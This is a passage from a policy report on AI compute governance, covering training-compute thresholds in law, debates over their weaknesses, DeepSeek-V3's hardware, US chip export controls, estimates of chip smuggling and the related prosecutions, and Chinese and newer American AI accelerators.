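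| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | publish safety plans, report serious incidents | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden issued the US order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The order also set a hardware threshold, which covered any cluster in a single data centre with fast enough links and a peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that peak would take about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, or 51,000 at 8 bits. The two state laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts a university or a new company that trains a very large model.

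EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer can try to show otherwise. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter category because of its capabilities or reach. Llama 3 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold but below the American ones.

Legislators also like training compute because it roughly tracks a developer's budget. The estimated cost of a 10^26 FLOP run depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and Koessler put it at about $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour. At 40% utilisation and typical 2024 rental prices, it would be about $150 million. Sastry and colleagues write that it would be at least $100 million, but the price and utilisation in their footnote give more than $500 million. Any of these sums is far more than a hobbyist or a university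 laboratory could afford.

In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and only a handful appeared to be above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the number rising faster each year. A regulator that could examine five models closely would have to work very differently with 165.

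### Hooker's critique and the reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She points out that no government explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Some known harms of larger models, such as memorising private data, already appear far below either number. Hooker also doubts that researchers can predict when dangerous abilities will emerge. Code-writing ability has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved much more erratically, and many published scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models.

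Much of Hooker's evidence that small models now beat large ones compares models by parameters, whereas the laws set their thresholds in operations, so the evidence is less decisive than it looks. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. By the formula 6PD, Llama took 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much. Llama is still clearly a better model made with less compute, but both models used far less than 10^25 FLOP, too little for the laws to impose special duties.

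The criticism of how the laws count FLOP is harder to answer. Hooker asks what a developer should report if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, or if one company continues training a model that another has released. A system may also combine several models that are each below the threshold. The US order's stricter limit for biology applied only to models trained primarily on biological data, so a developer could have avoided it by keeping biological data just under half of the total. One biological model had already exceeded the limit sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors.

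Heim and Koessler agree that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk, but they disagree with Hooker about what the thresholds are for. They think a threshold should be used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that the developer's obligations should then depend on the results of safety tests. The EU uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler think Hooker misrepresents the existing laws, which mostly require developers above the threshold to report and run tests.

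This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds burden harmless models, since an unnecessary safety test is a modest cost for a company that has spent $100 million on training. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never reaches the safety tests unless the regulator can pick it out by other means, as the Commission can.

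Hooker proposes replacing the fixed thresholds with one that covers the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. This rule would not go out of date as quickly. But developers could not know before training a model whether it would be covered, and the rule would cover the same share of models each year, however dangerous they were.

Events have favoured Hooker on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total. By 2025 some developers were using far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The EU and California also count later stages,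 so a developer cannot avoid their thresholds by moving work out of pre-training.

### Better algorithms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of policy. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. In late 2025, Epoch AI produced a new estimate from a wide range of capability tests and found a higher rate, though one broadly consistent with earlier work.

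Another study from 2025 suggests that these gains depend heavily on scale. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce the progress of 2012 to 2023, which the earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold. When they tested improvements one at a time on small models and added others from published work, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with compute. If they are right, developers with few chips have benefited much less from better algorithms than developers with many. Part of their result is extrapolated from small experiments, so it may not hold for frontier models.

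Small developers can also use distillation, which trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model can then reach comparable capability with much less compute, and perhaps stay below a legal threshold.

Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms help everyone, including the companies with the most chips. Frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If better algorithms also make each operation nearly three times as productive each year, a frontier company's effective compute grows more than elevenfold a year, while that of a company with a fixed stock of chips grows less than threefold. The most capable models will therefore still come from a few companies with very large clusters. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made a similar point when GPT-4 was the leading model, noting that frontier language models had consistently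 been those trained with the most compute.

The reply works only for the newest capabilities. A government that wanted to keep a particular capability out of reach would face cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. If the cost per operation on chips halves about every two years, the two trends together cut the cost of matching a given model roughly fourfold a year. A model that costs $150 million to train could then be matched for about $2.5 million three years later. Sastry and colleagues accept this and suggest that compute governance may mostly delay the spread of a capability, giving society time to prepare defences.

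Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds make the problem worse by giving developers another reason to use less compute. This effect is probably small, because halving the compute of a $150 million run saves the developer $75 million even without regulation.

### Compute spent when a model runs

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computation for each question. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and choose the best. None of this adds to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a legal threshold might become as powerful as one above it. The paper reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize, a test of reasoning on puzzles, in which performance kept rising through a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

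This can be cheap, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 100 billion parameters does about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, not counting attention. An answer with 10 million tokens of reasoning, perhaps 10,000 times the usual length, takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. At 10% utilisation, one H100 could do this in less than six hours, for about $12 in rental. That is too little computing to fall under any plausible rule on data centres.

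This approach has limits. Older models stop improving after a while, and a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Heim and Koessler also expected that improvements after pre-training would rarely let a model skip several generations. They wrote shortly before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length, and their expectation now seems too confident.

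Changing the law to include this compute is difficult, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the possibility of a second, lower threshold. A regulator would then have to decide how much extra computation brings a smaller model into scope, and be able to detect that computation.

The objection weakens the case for training thresholds more than the case for chip controls. A million of those long answers would take almost as many chip-hours as a training run of 10^25 FLOP. An individual can buy one such answer for a few dollars, but a company or an army that wants them in bulk still needs thousands of accelerators. As more of AI's power comes from compute at the time of use, the number of chips a country has may become a better guide to what it can do with AI, and the training compute of its models may become a worse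 one.

### Training spread over many sites

A regulator who looks for large data centres might miss a training run spread across many small ones. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered training over widely scattered chips infeasible because the chips had to exchange corrections after every step. Google had already split training between large sites with fast connections, but a few enormous data centres belonging to one company are not hard to find.

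Newer methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in late 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the groups combine their changes. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. Training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula 6PD, or about 1/170 of the EU threshold. The experiment showed that the method works over the internet, but a frontier run would need far more chips and exchange much larger updates.

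Even a successful run of this kind would use at least as many chip-hours as one in a single building. The developer would still have to buy or rent the chips, so sales and rental records could reveal the run. A rule that counts only the computing power in one data centre, as the US order's hardware threshold did, would be much easier to avoid.

### Small models with dangerous abilities

Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, over a hundred times less than GPT-4. Many universities would be able to train a model for designing pathogens if it needed only that much compute. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill with a 10^26 FLOP threshold in September 2024, he said that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it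 covered, or more so.

Defenders of compute governance largely concede this. Sastry and colleagues say that such models need other policies. One attempt is a lower compute threshold for biology models, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that it makes sense, because data quality matters much more for these tools and too many developers can afford the compute. Rules on who may order synthetic DNA would target the danger more directly. Large models may still be dangerous, so the risk from small ones is a reason to have other rules as well.

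### Power and privacy

A government that can see and ration computing power could abuse that ability. Reports on cloud customers might expose trade secrets or personal information, and a central register of the most valuable data centres would attract spies. Officials might favour politically connected companies or deny compute to critics. A remote off switch for chips would be a target for hackers. Sastry and colleagues list most of these dangers themselves and add that licensing could slow an economy that has benefited from letting people write and run software without permission.

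Their main safeguard is to regulate only data-centre AI chips, which they estimate made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Such a rule would not affect phones, laptops or games consoles. They also recommend judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and a review of every threshold at least once a year.

Keeping the scope narrow will get harder as chips get cheaper. If the cost per operation keeps halving about every two years, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $150 million now will cost around $5 million in ten years. A fixed threshold would by then cover many ordinary businesses and research groups, so regulators who want to protect privacy will have to raise it over time. But algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, and to keep catching models of that capability, regulators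 will have to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler discuss both pressures and leave open which way the threshold should move, since that depends on how dangerous the models turn out to be and how well society adapts to them.

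## 2025: DeepSeek, smuggling and Chinese chips test the controls

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained on Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of that year. A month later the company released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason at length before answering. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips. Politicians in Washington also questioned whether the export controls had achieved anything.

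### The hardware behind DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. The main stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, used 2.664 million of those, or about 54 days on the cluster. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

This figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek pointed out, earlier research and all test runs, though many people took it for the full cost of developing the model. It is also based on the cost of renting the GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that an H800 sold for $25,000 to $35,000, so buying the cluster would have cost $50 million to $70 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including many H20s, but DeepSeek did not confirm this.

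DeepSeek's figure for GPU-hours is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the formula 6PD gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses scaling laws to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure.

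Training Meta's Llama 3 405B took eleven times as many GPU-hours on a similar amount of text, and the model uses eleven times as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek therefore owed nearly all of its saving to its mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's chips did slightly less useful arithmetic per second than Meta's, although DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications at 8 bits and Meta used 16.

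A mixture of experts needs a lot of communication, because tokens have to travel between small networks on different chips. DeepSeek's engineers found that this communication would take about as long as the arithmetic. They limited each token to four servers and fed text into the pipeline from both ends, so that the chips could exchange data for one piece while computing another. They also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing blocks for moving data, and avoided tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links inside a server. The slow links that the 2022 rule had imposed made this extra engineering necessary and may have slowed the training, but they did not prevent it.

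Training at 8 bits also required careful engineering. The engineers found that the H800's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of precision in their running totals, so they moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 values. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

### Two readings of DeepSeek's success

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites V3 as evidence that export controls cannot completely prevent China from building near-frontier models, because V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with a fraction of the GPU-hours on inferior chips. Other Chinese developers also used H800s. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 for ERNIE 4.5, from the search company Baidu, and 512 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1.

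Defenders of the controls replied that V3 tested the weak 2022 rule, which had let DeepSeek buy H800s legally. BIS had closed this gap more than a year before V3 came out, but it could not recall chips already in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

V3 also needed about as much compute as the trend in algorithmic efficiency would suggest. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, matching GPT-4 in late 2024 should have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, which is a better model than GPT-4. Dario Amodei, who has a commercial interest in the question as head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic,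 made a similar argument in January 2025 and called for stronger controls.

The defenders are right about where the chips came from. But 2,048 GPUs is a small cluster, and a government that lets even a few thousand through cannot stop a developer from training a model like V3. The controls are more likely to limit the largest training runs, the number of experiments a company can try and the number of users it can serve, and V3 is poor evidence about any of these.

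### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the Biden administration announced its most ambitious chip control, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost anywhere. BIS gave broad exemptions to 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, and kept the near-ban on China and other countries under arms embargoes. It capped chip imports for each of the remaining countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and Malaysia.

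Each cap was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, which would have allowed a country about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 of the newer B200s. A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without using any of the cap. Large cloud companies could apply to build outside the caps if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and its close partners, and no more than 7% in any one other country.

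BIS mainly wanted to keep the largest clusters in friendly countries and to make smuggling harder by controlling sales to the countries that smugglers used on the way to China. Nvidia objected that the rule would throw away America's lead. Microsoft warned that countries under a cap would turn to China for their chips. This was a reasonable long-term worry, although in 2025 Chinese manufacturers could not meet demand even at home.

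On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with the caps, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. Officials called the rule too bureaucratic and said it insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. That week President Trump visited the Gulf, where his government was discussing a deal that, according to Reuters, could let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. With the rule unenforced, exporters could still send H100s to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence.

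### The H20 dispute

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, the two strengths that TPP does not measure.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s by then. At about $12,000 each, that is around 1.5 million chips, but they amount to only 220,000 H100e because they do arithmetic slowly. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

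The ban lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD agreed to the same terms for a similar chip, the MI308. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. Security specialists objected that if the chip was dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the US Treasury would not make it safer.

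By then Beijing had turned against the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, including hidden remote controls. Nvidia denied building any such controls. Officials then pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter of the ban. In December the US government moved on to a more powerful chip, the H200.

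### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 40 times the computing power that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, and three times that of all the H20s. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

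Epoch AI worked from two directions. On the exporting side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. Suppose 150,000 H100e remain after the reductions. If investigators detect 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000, but it rises to 600,000 if they detect 25% and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, with a median of 25%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling.

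For its estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and mostly used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each. Journalists could find some of these sellers easily because reselling the chips is legal inside China. This approach gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, and the export-side approach gives about 530,000. Both rely partly on the same press reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

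Two of the documented cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000. One is the Super Micro case described below. The other is a gap between the number of chips that the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported and the number that Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centres. This gap does not prove that the missing chips went to China.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. They found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their estimate to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. His total is lower than Epoch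 AI's mostly because Epoch AI assumes more B200s, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 90,000 H100s at $35,000 each, a typical price per GPU in complete servers. This supports the view that smuggling was large, but the figures cover only one route and one product category, so they can't establish the total.

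### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought cases worth about $3 billion in total, nearly all of it in one indictment.

| Defendants | Alleged scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (New York, March 2026) | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted within weeks | one guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
| Lui (California, October 2026) | more than $300 million of servers | arrested |
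| Hsu and Hao Global (Texas, 2025) | at least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | both pleaded guilty |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen (Florida, November 2025) | 400 A100s | arrested |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (March 2026) | servers intended for China | charged |

The largest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of these servers in 2024 and 2025 on the defendants' instructions. Prosecutors say that most went on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a figure. Their evidence includes surveillance footage and messages between the defendants.

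Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, has pleaded not guilty. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, remains a fugitive. The third defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, admitted conspiracy and obstruction of justice on 8 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies it. Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports a delay until March 2027.

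A week before Sun's plea, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a $7.6 million order for 27 H100 servers. The paperwork listed Malaysia as the destination, but an alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Each server holds eight GPUs, so the price was about $35,000 per GPU. That is a normal price, so the order itself would not have looked suspicious.

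The alleged value of a case can far exceed the value of the chips that arrived. In the Hao Global case, Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports at least $160 million of exports and attempted exports, and the seizure of more than $50 million worth of GPUs. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 GPUs as having reached China, worth about $53 million at $30,000 each. In the last case in the table, CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia said the accused had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it.

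Smugglers have good reason to take the risk. Controlled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the normal price, and one seller in Epoch AI's list got $103 million for chips worth about $50 million. Conspiring to break the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, but a California court sentenced one Chinese citizen to only a year and a day in June 2026, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

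### Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese accelerators

The telecommunications company Huawei makes the leading Chinese accelerators, the Ascend series. The main Ascend product in 2025 was the 910C, which joins two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Huawei announced the two 950 models in September 2025 for release in 2026, so the table shows their planned figures. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

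| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | 128 GB | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | not given | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | not given | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 |

The 910C's rated speed is about three-quarters of an H100's and five times an H20's. The 950 models are slower than the 910C at 8-bit arithmetic, but they can use floating-point numbers at that precision, while the 910C can use only whole numbers. Nvidia's B200, which was already on sale, does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, four and a half times the speed planned for the 950s.

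Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables and can perform up to about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that CloudMatrix draws almost four times as much power as the Nvidia rack. This is less of a handicap in China than elsewhere, because China has a shortage of good chips but fairly plentiful electricity.

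The main limit is production. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines, so it makes 7-nanometre chips with older equipment and loses many to defects. Huawei also got dies from TSMC through another company, in apparent breach of US rules, before TSMC cut off that customer in 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number of dies at more than two million, enough for a million 910Cs. When the analysis firm TechInsights took a 910C apart in 2025, it found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

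High-bandwidth memory may be an even tighter limit. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had built up large stocks, and Chinese memory makers were not yet producing it in volume. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later estimated about 800,000. Much of the difference probably comes from how one counts the dies from TSMC. If Kessler was right and all the chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 H100e, less than a third of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China during 2025.

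Several other Chinese companies sell accelerators. Cambricon, a specialist chip designer, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, though from a very low base. Baidu connected 30,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips in one cluster, and Alibaba designs an accelerator roughly comparable to the H20. All these companies depend on much the same scarce manufacturing capacity and memory.

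### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has shown that large training runs on its Ascend chips are possible. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends. At six FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends, at 30% utilisation. The Chinese company iFlytek trains its language models on Ascends, and Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on them.

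These companies have reasons to advertise Chinese hardware, and Huawei's engineers know their own chip better than any customer does. DeepSeek had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged it to train R1's successor on Ascends, but that it went back to Nvidia chips for training after repeated technical failures and used Ascends only for inference. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years, but thinks they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost if they had to.

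### Nvidia's argument and the reply

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei money to improve its chips and gives developers a reason to write software for them. Huawei could then sell its chips around the world. Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and in October 2025 he said it had fallen to zero. He would rather have Chinese researchers, who by his estimate make up half of the world's AI researchers, depend on American technology.

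The usual reply is that Huawei's sales were limited by how many chips it could make. If Huawei can sell every Ascend it makes, neither banning nor allowing Nvidia's chips changes its output in the short run. China had also decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and set up a large state fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014. Beijing's response to the H20 weakens Huang's case further. When the US government allowed sales again, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip, so Huawei would have had a protected market even without the US ban.

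Huang's argument is stronger on software and over a longer period. Developers stay with Nvidia because they have years of code written for CUDA, and a ban makes Chinese developers write theirs for Ascend. Cambricon's sales also suggest that Chinese chip designers earn substantial revenue when customers can't buy Nvidia's chips. Whether this matters depends on how soon China can make advanced dies and memory in large numbers. The controls on chip-making machines are meant to delay that, so Huang's argument applies much less to them than to controls on finished chips.

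### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The controls have most clearly affected the number of chips China has. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or produced about 1.2 million H100e, or 5% to 6% of the world's stock. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises the total to about 1.9 million, or 8% to 9%. That is a small share for a country with the world's second-largest economy and several of its biggest internet companies. China was short of good chips rather than money, since Alibaba alone had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years.

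The effect on models is much harder to see. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many capability tests, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag seems short, given that American companies had roughly ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Chinese developers learn from published research, and some may have trained on the outputs of American models, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. Benchmarks may also miss differences that users notice.

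Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls. American companies were already ahead before October 2022 and had more capital. The controls also took effect slowly, since Chinese developers bought H800s and A800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025. If the chip shortage matters most for later and larger training runs, measuring the lag only up to 2025 would understate the effect of the shortage.

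Chinese developers mostly describe the shortage as real. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model contained less world knowledge than the leading American models because DeepSeek had used less compute to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and that Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Tencent, China's largest games company, told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips, although it had earlier said its stockpile was large enough to train several more generations of models.

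These accounts agree with the estimates of China's chip stock, although some of the speakers may want to excuse a weaker model or lobby for looser controls. Lobbying is an unlikely motive in a technical paper. The controls very probably made Chinese AI companies run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The evidence that the controls kept China's best models further behind is much weaker.

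## 2025 and 2026: the current chips, who trains on them and who owns them

While Chinese developers worked with H800s, H20s and Ascends, American developers moved on to newer chips. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation in late 2024, and by mid-2025 Blackwell made up most of its AI chip sales. Google opened its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, to cloud customers in November 2025. Their successors, Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i, arrived in 2026.

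The table uses the makers' published specifications. Computing speed is in trillions of dense operations per second, memory bandwidth in trillions of bytes per second, and two-way link speed in billions of bytes per second. A dash means either that the chip lacks that mode or that Google's comparison of the two new TPUs omits the figure.

| Chip | Available | 4-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Largest linked group |
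|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | late 2024 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 186 GB | 8.0 | 1,800 | 72 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | mid-2025 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 | 1,800 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | 35,000 (training), 50,000 (inference) | 17,500 | 288 GB | 22 | 3,600 | 72 |
| Ironwood (TPU v7) | November 2025 | – | 4,614 | 192 GB | 7.4 | 1,200 | 9,216 |
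| TPU 8t | promised for 2026 | 12,600 | – | 216 GB | 6.5 | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | promised for 2026 | 10,100 | – | 288 GB | 8.6 | 2,400 | 1,152 |

Blackwell and Ironwood have similar peak 8-bit speeds. In H100-equivalents (H100e), which are based on that speed, a GB200 counts as 2.53 and an Ironwood as 2.33. Rubin is much faster, at about 8.8.

Google compares speeds at different precisions when it says that an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. The 8t pod's peak is 121 quintillion operations per second at 4 bits, while Ironwood's is 42.5 quintillion at 8 bits. If the 8t runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, as most chips with a 4-bit mode do, its pod is about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood's at 8 bits.

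### From servers to racks and pods

An H100 server connects eight GPUs through NVLink. The usual Blackwell system, the NVL72, connects 72 in a single rack, with a combined memory of more than 13 trillion bytes. The larger NVLink group eases the limit that led Meta to split Llama 3's matrices only among GPUs in the same server, and DeepSeek to send each token to at most four servers. In an NVL72, a mixture-of-experts model can spread its small networks over all 72 GPUs and send a token to any of them at full NVLink speed.

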